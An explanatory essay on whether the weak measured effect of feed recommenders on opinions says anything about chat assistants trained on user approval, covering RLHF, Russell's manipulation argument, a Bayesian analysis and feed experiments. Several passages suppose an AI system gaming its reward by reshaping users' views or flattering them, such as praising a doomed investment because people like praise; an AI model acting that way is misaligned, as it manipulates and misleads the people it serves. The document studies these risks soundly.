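# Does the Weak Record of Recommender Systems Predict Anything About Conversational AI Trained on User Approval?

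## How do recommenders and conversational assistants learn from the people who use them?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders existing items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Recommenders fill the Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage and the rows of films on Netflix. A conversational assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a language model that writes its own replies to people. Companies adjust both kinds of system according to how people react to them. Critics worry that a system adjusted this way could raise its score by changing the people who react, for instance by making them angrier or easier to please.

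Researchers have studied for years whether recommenders change their users' opinions and tastes, and most of their experiments find little change. Some people expect the same of conversational assistants, while others think the two systems are too different to compare. Deciding who is right requires some knowledge of how each system works.

### The recommender's loop

Platforms keep the details of their recommenders private, but the general design is well known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs it from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The system starts with everything it could show, such as every post by a user's friends or every song on Spotify. Automated filters remove what the platform forbids. A fast, rough model then retrieves about 500 plausible candidates, because scoring millions of items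 carefully for each visit would take too long.

Next comes ranking. A larger model estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will click on it, like it, share it and so on. X (2026) published the code of its For You feed, which predicts fifteen such actions, among them replying, watching a video, muting the author and reporting the post. A formula combines the predictions into one number:

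score(u, i) = w₁·P(click) + w₂·P(like) + w₃·P(share) + …

Here u is the user, i is the item, each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the company sets. On X, blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post that is likely to provoke them sinks. If C is the catalogue of available items and the screen has room for k of them, the system in its simplest form picks

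L* = the list of k items from C with the highest total score(u, i).

Real platforms add terms to this formula, such as a penalty for suspected spam. As a last step before showing the list to the user, they reorder the top items so that, for example, one author does not fill the whole screen.

The probabilities come from records of what earlier users did. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for LinkedIn's feed, which serves 1.2 billion members. The system logs each post it displays and whether the member lingered, liked, commented, shared or scrolled past, and the ranking model trains on those logs. LinkedIn's older model trained first on three weeks of logs, then on new ones every day. Its replacement also trains on new logs every day, and it reads up to 1,000 of a member's most recent logged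 posts, in order, before predicting the next reaction.

*DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker built for the Disney+ homepage that estimates whether someone will start a given title and how long they will watch it. The model learns to distinguish each title a person watched from others drawn at random from the catalogue. It can only rank titles already in the catalogue, so it must put one first even if none suits the viewer. People add posts to a social network all the time, but when a user opens the app, the recommender can likewise choose only from posts that already exist.

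These systems predict engagement, a general name for measured use of a service, such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* defines the word more narrowly, as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions, and explains why companies rely on it. A company may want revenue or contented customers, but an algorithm can't use either goal directly to choose the next post. It can use engagement, which can be measured for each post. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. Even so, most predictions miss. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

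### The assistant's loop

The first stage in building an assistant is pretraining, in which engineers train a neural network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. This stage doesn't use anyone's approval, and the resulting model converses poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about a governor of Florida, gambling legislation and plant breeders' rights. Developers next train the model on example questions with good answers, which teaches it the format of a reply.

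Human ratings come in after that. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI showed hired raters between four and nine replies to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) sets out. People cannot rate the enormous number of replies that training produces, so developers use the rankings to build a reward model: a model trained to predict how well people will rate a reply, whose score they then use to train or select replies. The usual method ties scores to choices by the formula

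P(people prefer reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that about 73% of raters should prefer A.

Then comes reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it toward those that earn more reward. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. In Lambert's account the standard aim is to maximise

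E[r(x, y)] − β·D(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the expected score of a reply y to a prompt x. The second is a penalty for drift. D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model π has moved from the earlier model π₀ in the probabilities it gives to different texts, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Developers add the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a system optimized too hard for its score will produce replies that score well for bad reasons. The formula has no equivalent of the catalogue C, because the search runs over any text the model could write.

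User approval is feedback that users themselves give on an assistant's replies, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas hired raters work from guidelines. A company can collect this feedback after release and train on it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's thumbs data in spring 2025. Meta has described the process in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used the heart that people could attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart. The team gathered a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and chose them so that a tenth had hearts. They then trained a reward model to predict which replies had hearts.

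They then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), both scored by models built on the work of expert raters. The weight on the predicted heart was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. For each prompt the chatbot wrote four replies, and training moved it toward the best-scoring one, with a penalty for drift. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, users gave 28% more hearts to the version with the highest heart weight than to the version with none, a rise from 0.1% of replies to about 0.128%. Each new heart can be used in the next round of training. Han and colleagues trace their method to the way recommenders learn from clicks, views and likes.

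Assistants are trained on user approval to widely varying degrees. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether users like a reply as one source of reward, alongside correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with the company's written rules. Lambert treats human ratings as one part of a longer process that now also rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics. Assistants are also updated less often than recommenders. OpenAI made five major updates to one ChatGPT model in about a year, while LinkedIn updates its ranker daily.

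### What the loops share, and where they part

Recommenders and conversational assistants both adjust toward a measured reaction that stands in for the user's interest, sometimes poorly. YouTube ranked videos by clicks, and misleading thumbnails spread until it switched to watch time in 2012. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking picked for them. Approval can also miss accuracy, as when Meta's model for predicting heart reactions was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones.

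Some researchers see enough in common between recommenders and conversational assistants to study them together. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 articles and used "recommenders" to cover social feeds, online shops, navigation apps and generative AI. The technology has also converged, since X built its ranker by adapting the code of a language model, Grok-1. But at least four differences could affect how they influence people.

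One difference is that a recommender ranks things that other people made for their own audiences, and it affects its users only through those things. An assistant writes a reply to one person's question and can answer that person's objection in the next message.

Another concerns whether training accounts for later rewards. A system is myopic if it optimizes only the immediate reward and ignores how its action changes later ones. LinkedIn's model is myopic in this sense because it predicts what a member will do with the post in front of them. Platforms do make some manual adjustments for longer-term effects. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), they may add variety to a feed because a narrower feed can wear users out over time, even if it is more engaging today. Standard training of assistants on human ratings is also myopic, even though conversations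 have many turns. Lambert points out that it usually treats one prompt and one reply as the whole episode, and the reply has no effect on which prompt comes next. Developers can choose to train over longer exchanges.

The signals also differ. Recommenders collect engagement data on almost every item as people use them, and a person who stops to read something infuriating still counts as engaged. Users have to give approval deliberately, and they rarely do. The businesses behind the signals may differ too. Social media companies tune feeds for session length and return visits because those measure the attention they sell to advertisers, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

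Finally, people open a feed to see what is there, whereas they ask an assistant a question because they want an answer, sometimes one they plan to act on. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was seeing far more use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

### Three things that "influence" can mean

Suppose a woman who takes the bus to work starts to see cycling videos in her feed and watches them for twenty minutes each evening instead of reading. So far, the feed has only captured her attention. A month later, a pollster asks about the town's plan for a cycle lane, and she rates it 60 out of 100, when she would once have said 50. This is attitude change, a shift in a stated opinion on an issue, person or group. Preference change is a shift in what a person wants that remains when the information and options before them are held fixed. Her preferences have changed if, after deleting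 the app, she wants to cycle when she used to want the bus, even though the bus, the bicycle, the weather and her knowledge of them are the same as before. If she had taken up cycling because she learned from a video about a new path along the river, she would have been acting on new information, and her preferences would not have changed.

A platform's logs record what users do, such as spending twenty minutes on it, but not what they think. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) describe a similar gap in research on recommenders. They distinguish what people engage with, what the system shows them and what they think, and they criticize many studies for showing that what people see has changed without checking whether their thinking has. They recommend measuring thoughts separately from behaviour, most simply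 by asking people. A change in preferences is even harder to establish, because an experimenter has to rule out new information and new options as the cause.

Effects in this field are often small on average, but the totals can be large across many users. LinkedIn's new ranker raised time spent by 2.10% over the old one. For a member who spends an hour a week on the feed, that is about 75 seconds. Across 100 million such members, it is 2.1 million hours a week, on top of whatever the old ranker, already tuned by LinkedIn, contributed. Similarly, a system that moves 0.5% of 100 million voters from one side of a question to the other has moved 500,000 people, which can decide a close vote.

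An average also doesn't show how an effect is distributed. A mean shift of half a point on a 100-point scale could come from everyone moving half a point, or from one person in a hundred moving fifty points and the rest not moving. Stray and colleagues raise this possibility for recommenders. They also suggest that exposure to the same themes over years may have a larger effect than any single item, though the effect may level off because people have limited time for a feed and also hear from friends and family. A short experiment that reports only a mean can miss large effects on a few people and effects that build slowly.

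## What is the argument from weak recommenders to harmless assistants?

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a recommender algorithm designed to maximize clicks can do better by changing the user, so that her clicks become easier to predict, than by just finding posts she already likes. He says people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so an algorithm that learns from experience will learn to push people toward the extremes.

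A made-up example shows how an algorithm could get more clicks by changing a user's tastes. Suppose a woman with mixed political views clicks on 5% of the posts that suit her best now, while a committed partisan clicks on 10% of partisan posts. An algorithm that caters to her current tastes gets 50 clicks from 1,000 posts. A second algorithm starts with 100 partisan posts. She clicks on only 3 of them, but they turn her into a partisan, so she clicks on 90 of the remaining 900, for a total of 93. This can happen without any programmer intending it, as long as training favours whatever brings in more clicks over all 1,000 posts, whereas a system scored only on the next click would not do it.

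Russell blamed this process for the resurgence of fascism and thought it might one day end the European Union and NATO. If a few lines of code could do so much, he wrote, "imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do."

He has since repeated the claim. On the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), he called feed algorithms "very, very simple" and said they learn to manipulate people without knowing that people exist. He told the World Economic Forum (2022) that hundreds of nudges a day, for days on end, can move someone's beliefs and preferences "a long way".

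As evidence, Russell described in the podcast an exchange with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun had argued that only someone very stupid would give a powerful system the wrong objective and release it on a global scale. Russell offered click-through as an example, and LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped using click-through years ago because it was the wrong objective. The story supports Russell's point that a large company can choose a bad objective, but it doesn't show whether anyone's politics changed as a result.

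### Sceptics who still worry

In 2021 Zach Groff, a reader of the book, asked whether anyone had evidence for the claim. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users in this way, but doubted that existing ones did. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be indistinguishable from noise and small compared with the gain from matching posts to people's existing tastes. In the made-up example above, if the 100 partisan posts converted only one user in twenty, the second algorithm would average 50.25 clicks per user, against 50 for the first, a difference that training could easily miss.

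Groff also thought that people were confusing learning about new options with a change in preferences. If YouTube shows someone a new channel and she then watches its other videos, she has become more predictable, but she may have wanted that kind of video all along. Groff read Russell as making the stricter claim that algorithms change what people want even when their information stays the same.

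People who replied to Groff pointed to the many stories of relatives transformed by years of partisan television. If news channels can do that, a feed that steers people to such channels could do it too. Groff was unsure whether the channels had changed what viewers wanted or had only given them information, some of it false. He also noted that a feed would have to recommend such material repeatedly, and he expected the clicks on each video to affect the algorithm far more than any later change in the viewer. He wrote that if he was wrong about that, people were much more vulnerable to existing algorithms than he had thought.

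To test Russell's explanation, another participant asked whether training would still produce an algorithm that showed people so much extreme political content if that content did not make anyone more predictable. The participant guessed that it would, because such content also attracts clicks right away. If so, an extreme feed is not evidence that the algorithm has learned to change people.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, reviewed several widely read arguments for worrying about recommenders and found them unconvincing. One was from *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, in which Vendrov and Nixon proposed that more people should work on making recommenders serve their users. It said that popular feeds were extremely addictive and had side effects including damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. Shah checked the four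 links given for these claims and found two news articles, a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and a paper on phones and cognitive capacity that was no more evidence against recommenders than against email. Vendrov and Nixon agreed, and in October 2021 they added a note calling the evidence for concrete harms "quite weak and speculative" but saying that their main argument did not depend on it.

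Shah had a similar reaction to an interview with Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry. The interviewer pointed out that WhatsApp, which could serve as a rough control group because it has no advertisements or recommender, also had bad outcomes. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible, which Shah took as a point against Harris's case.

Even so, Shah wrote that he was not convinced that recommenders were a major problem, or that they weren't. In his view, an armchair theory about a technology with billions of users is barely better than a guess, and even middling data should override it. The same standard would apply to a theory that assistants must be harmless because recommenders are.

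Shah also separated two worries that people often conflate. One is that recommenders polarize people as a side effect of optimizing for engagement. The other is that someone might build tools designed to persuade. He wrote of such tools, "I'm confident we could (eventually) do the latter if we tried to", but he was unsure whether people would try and what would follow if they did. He could also imagine good results, and thought that an AI that responded to vaccine skeptics in their own language would have far more impact than existing fact-checking.

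An assistant trained on user approval partly fits both worries. Its developers aim to satisfy users, so any change in their opinions would be a side effect, as with a recommender. But it can also argue, explain and reply to objections, as a tool built for persuasion would.

Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, discussed this middle case in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). Barnes called the effects of persuasion on social media "probably overblown" and doubted that social media increases polarization. Barnes's figures on political persuasion in general were also small. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning in either direction between 2011 and 2017, and studies that found any effect from propaganda typically found one of one or two percentage points of the vote. Barnes added that past fears about the public's grasp of the truth have usually been wrong, so new warnings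 should require better evidence than usual.

Even so, Barnes worried about assistants and AI companions, partly because people might spend much more time in personal conversation with them than any human persuader can offer. Barnes also warned that developers who tune a model on "naive customer feedback" will tend to get one that tells people what they want to hear and reinforces their misconceptions. In Barnes's central scenario for the future, assistants earn the best feedback on contentious topics by arguing well for the user's existing position and presenting a weak version of the other side.

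Barnes also considered an assistant that answers everyday questions reliably when people can check the answers, so that about half of its users come to trust it over their friends on matters they can't check and let it filter their news. Barnes gave a 30% chance that this would become technically possible early enough to matter, meaning at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes also gave 30% to an AI companion with about as much influence on someone's opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and 15% to an AI that about half of people would come to trust above all other sources, even after a warning that it might be lying. Barnes called these figures "very made-up", but they show that someone can consider persuasion on social media weak and still take persuasion by assistants seriously.

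The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *Scapegoating the Algorithm* that America's trouble in agreeing on basic facts runs deeper than social media. Yet he expects language models to have a marked effect on public opinion. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him as calling them a "technocratising force" that will shift influence back to experts. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) discusses an article with some survey evidence for that contrast between AI and social media. If Williams is right, assistants could have a strong influence that many people would welcome.

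### The optimist's inference

Groff, Shah, Barnes and Williams all doubt the common story about recommenders, but none of them concludes that assistants will have little influence. Writers who draw that conclusion from recommenders' record are hard to find. The closest is probably Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford.

After 2016, many people believed that Cambridge Analytica had swung elections by microtargeting, the use of personal data to send each voter a tailored message. Later research largely debunked this, but in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon thinks fears about AI have revived the myth. He expects AI to have only a limited effect on elections. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, which draws on a review by Simon and Sacha Altay, makes a similar case: mass persuasion is hard, target audiences are difficult to reach,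 and AI-driven microtargeting has done little for political campaigns.

Simon's argument differs from the optimist's in several ways. It concerns microtargeting, which campaigns use to aim advertisements, rather than recommenders. He writes about elections, where opinions are unusually firm, rather than advice on health, money or a marriage. He also accepts that AI models can change people's minds in experiments, though he points out that researchers paid the participants to talk to the models. One of his reasons, that a political message has to compete for attention in a crowded feed, applies less well to assistants, because someone who asks an assistant a question has already given it their attention.

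The full inference therefore has to be reconstructed. Stated as strongly as possible, it runs:

1. For years, companies have tuned recommenders on the behaviour of billions of people.
2. If tuning a system on people's reactions gave it a strong influence on what they think and want, recommenders would have that influence by now.
3. Most experiments find that recommenders change opinions and tastes little.
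4. So tuning a system on people's reactions does not, by itself, give it a strong influence. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. Assistants trained on user approval have no other feature that would give them a strong influence.
6. So these assistants will have little influence on what their users think and want. (From 4 and 5.)
7. Training on approval can do serious harm only by changing what users think and want.
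8. So training assistants on approval will do little harm. (From 6 and 7.)

The inference is appealing because recommenders are the largest trial so far of software that learns from human reactions, and forecasts of disaster should be checked against the results. Russell himself treated recommenders as evidence about more intelligent systems. A weak effect should therefore be somewhat reassuring, if a strong one would have been a warning.

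It is unclear how much comfort the weak record of recommenders offers about assistants. Russell reasoned that if simple algorithms manipulate people, intelligent ones will do it better. Someone can accept that conditional and deny that simple algorithms manipulate people, but still not know what intelligent ones will do.

Premise 5 is meant to fill this gap, and it needs more defense than any other premise. Barnes rejects it because assistants offer long personal conversations. Shah's confidence in tools built to persuade also counts against it, at least if an assistant trained for approval picks up some of those tools' abilities.

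Premise 2 is also open to doubt, because of Groff's own objection. He argued that an algorithm raises its score less by changing people than by catering to the tastes they already have. If so, a recommender could leave its users as they are for that reason, even if people are fairly easy to change. An assistant with a different score to maximize might score higher by changing them.

Premise 7 can be false even if all the earlier premises are true. Suppose a man has already decided to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. He asks an assistant about the plan, the assistant praises it because people like praise, and he goes ahead. His opinion hasn't changed, so a study of attitude change would record no effect. Yet an honest answer might have saved him the money. Barnes's worry about systems that reinforce existing beliefs is about this kind of harm.

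### Three ways to explain a weak record

Assume for now that premise 3 is right and that recommenders have changed people little. What that implies for assistants depends on the reason. Three explanations of how people respond to such systems cover most of the possibilities:

- S: Any system tuned on people's reactions moves them easily.
- H: People are hard to move, whatever the system.
- A: Some systems could move people a good deal, but recommenders are too limited a tool to do it.

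Russell's claim fits S, since he thinks even very simple algorithms have changed people a great deal. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier comes close to H. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that misinformation is barely a problem today and is unlikely to become one soon, because people judge what they hear better than their critics suppose. Barnes's fear of assistants fits A best. The truth could well be a mixture, for example if people are hard to sway on politics but easy to sway on which phone to buy, but the reasoning is easier to follow if we assume that exactly one explanation is correct.

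A short calculation using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows how far a weak record should change someone's mind. Here "strong influence" means that assistants trained on approval substantially change what many of their regular users think or want. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Explanation | Probability before seeing the record | Chance of a weak record if true | Probability after seeing the record | Chance of strong assistant influence if true |
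|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: people are easily moved | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.9 |
| H: people are hard to move | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.477 | 0.1 |
| A: recommenders are a limited tool | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.477 | 0.8 |

If any tuned system moves people easily, years of experiments on feeds should have revealed large effects, so the probability of a weak record would be only 0.1. The other two explanations, that people are hard to move and that recommenders are just a limited tool, both make a weak record very likely. Under the first, an assistant will probably also fail to move people, while under the second, an assistant without recommenders' limits will probably succeed. The probability of success in that case is 0.8 rather than higher because the assistant may have limits of its own.

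Before anyone looks at the record, the probability of strong assistant influence is

0.30 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.585, or about 0.59.

To take the record into account, multiply each starting probability by the chance of a weak record. This gives 0.030 for S and 0.315 for each of the others, a total of 0.660. Dividing each figure by the total gives the fourth column of the table. The probability of strong assistant influence is now

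0.045 × 0.9 + 0.477 × 0.1 + 0.477 × 0.8 ≈ 0.47.

The weak record cuts the probability of S from 0.30 to less than 0.05, but it lowers the probability of strong assistant influence only from about 0.59 to 0.47. The second drop is smaller because H and A, which predicted the record equally well, each gain half of the probability that S loses, and strong influence is almost as likely under A as under S.

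Better experiments on feeds would help little. Even if they ruled out S, H and A would each have a probability of 0.5, and the probability of strong influence would be 0.45.

The record is even less informative if the existing studies were so short, or measured opinions so crudely, that they would often miss a large effect. The chance of a weak record under S might then be 0.5 instead of 0.1. In that case, the probability of S would fall only to 0.19, and the probability of strong assistant influence would drop from about 0.59 to 0.54.

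The starting probabilities matter more than the record does. Someone already convinced that people are stubborn might give H 0.60, A 0.10 and S 0.30. For this person, the probability of strong influence falls from 0.41 to 0.23, and the optimist's conclusion looks sound. For someone who gives A 0.60 and H 0.10, the same evidence lowers it only from 0.76 to 0.71. Both agree that recommenders did little, but their conclusions differ widely because they disagreed from the start about why a recommender would fail. Studies of recommenders that report only how much people changed can't resolve that disagreement.

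Evidence that is more likely under H than under A, or the reverse, can change the probability of strong assistant influence more. Such evidence could come from tests of assistants or from studies of how much canvassers, advertisers and friends influence people. With the original starting probabilities, the probability of strong assistant influence is 0.47 after the weak record. A new finding with a chance of 0.8 under S or A and 0.2 under H would raise it to about 0.68. A finding with those chances reversed would lower it to about 0.25.

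## How much have recommenders changed what people think and want?

The optimist's premise is that recommenders changed people's opinions and tastes little in most experiments. A small measured effect is more informative if the experiment would have detected a large one, which depends on who took part, what the researchers changed and for how long, and what they measured.

Almost all of these experiments are about politics, mostly in the United States. Many measure affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other one. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

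### Switching the algorithm off

The best-known experiment ran for three months on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They randomly assigned consenting users to either the usual algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, polarization on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

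Other experiments in the same project had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, and polarization did not change. In another, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the content people saw from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third from late September to late December 2020. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

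Tom Cunningham, an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, calculates in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that the changes to Facebook's ranking moved affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile.

Meta, which owns both platforms, helped design the studies. Michael Wagner, a professor assigned to evaluate the collaboration, called them rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. The comparison was also imperfect. Iyer notes that people who lost the algorithmic feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own recommenders. Their friends still had algorithmic feeds, which influenced what those friends shared. According to Cunningham, Facebook had sharply reduced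 the partisan content in circulation before the experiments began, which left less for a new ranking to change.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) tested a blunter change on a much larger scale, in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform that resembles TikTok. Some of them received random posts instead of personalized ones. Their exposure to "toxic" posts, meaning hateful content about minority groups, fell by 27%, but their overall use of the platform fell by 35%. According to the paper's abstract, exposure fell mainly because the users most interested in toxic posts spent less time on the platform. When those users saw such posts, they engaged with them more than before. Their interest evidently persisted without personalized posts, though the experiment could not establish whether years of personalized videos had helped to create it.

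### Slanting the recommendations on YouTube

In 2018 the writer Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that YouTube's algorithm kept recommending more extreme versions of whatever people watched, so that even videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested claims of this kind in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a website that looked like YouTube, stocked it with real YouTube videos, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments.

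In the first three, each person watched a starting video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next video from four recommendations, and did this up to four times. Some people always got two recommendations from each side of the debate, while others got three that took the same side as the video they had just watched. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and right after it, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

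The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Only two of the shifts in opinion were statistically distinguishable from zero, both in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Conservatives became 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would have detected a large one. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos, and whether the videos grew more extreme made no difference to their opinions.

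Liu and colleagues analysed over 130,000 recommendations and argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who say algorithms polarize people. But each person made only a few choices, and the slant of the recommendations changed those choices modestly. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Over four choices, this comes to about a quarter of a video for a liberal and half a video for a conservative, a difference unlikely to change anyone's mind about the minimum wage.

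When people's viewing differed more, their opinions did too. Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. So the videos had some power to persuade, and a recommender that changed someone's viewing every day for years might have a larger effect than one that changed it for 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

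Another experiment on YouTube used automated accounts instead of people. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) started with 125 viewing histories of real Americans, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Most came from heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always played the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the third picked at random from the homepage.

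The bots that followed the recommender ended up with less partisan videos than the real people chose, and the gap was widest for the people who watched the most far-right content. If the recommender pulled people toward extremes, the bots' videos should have been more partisan. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had bots switch from far-right videos to moderate ones, and far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, although a few remained on the homepage. They conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences.

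That is good evidence about what YouTube was recommending at the time, but little evidence about whether recommendations change people. Bots have no opinions to change, and the method takes the real viewers' preferences as given. Suppose a man discovered far-right channels through a recommendation in 2016 and came to love them. By 2021 he would appear in the data as someone who seeks out far-right videos on his own, and the recommender would look like a moderating influence on him.

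Both YouTube experiments took place after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. YouTube said the change had cut the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%. Nobody can recreate the older version to test it, so the early critics may have been right about it.

### Reranking a feed to change people's feelings

Some researchers have rearranged feeds to try to make people feel warmer or colder toward their political opponents. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes one such experiment, with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find hostile political posts. The extension flagged any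 post that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, among them animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

For the first three days of the experiment, everyone saw their normal feed. For the next seven, the extension pushed the hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added extra ones for others, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds. In a survey the day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 points warmer than their comparison group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.48 points colder.

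The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points for the first estimate and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the second, so either effect could be trivial or nearly twice as large as reported. People's anger while scrolling also rose or fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, but the survey afterwards showed no difference in emotions. Nobody checked whether the change in feelings toward the other party lasted beyond that survey.

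The experiment shows that a week of different posts can change how people feel about their political opponents. It doesn't show that X's own algorithm has this effect, because Piccardi and colleagues compared X's feed with versions they had deliberately made less or more hostile. An algorithm that maximizes engagement would make the feed more hostile only if hostile posts drew more engagement. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

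*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test of the same idea. For up to six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension rearranged the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people randomly assigned to one of five alternative rankings. One ranking raised posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and lowered insults and outrage. Another added posts from credible news organizations across the political spectrum. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept their normal feeds for comparison.

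On average, the new rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 points. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the last four decades, so the drop equals about two and a half years of growth. The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

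The six months of reranking that Stray and colleagues tested did not have a far larger effect than the single week that Piccardi and colleagues tested. This is a reason to doubt that a feed's effects add up week after week, and that one can estimate its effect over a decade by multiplying the result of a short experiment. The comparison is rough, because the two teams changed different things and measured feelings differently, and the extension used by Stray and colleagues worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones.

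### Switching the algorithm on

The experiments at Meta took an algorithm away from people who were already used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of giving an algorithm to people who weren't using it. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Of the Americans recruited for the study, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

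About half of the chronological users therefore switched the algorithm on, and about half of the algorithmic users switched it off. The table compares each group with similar people who kept their existing feed. The figures are in standard deviations, and a positive figure for a political view means a shift in the conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
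|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Index of all these political views | +0.12 | +0.02 |
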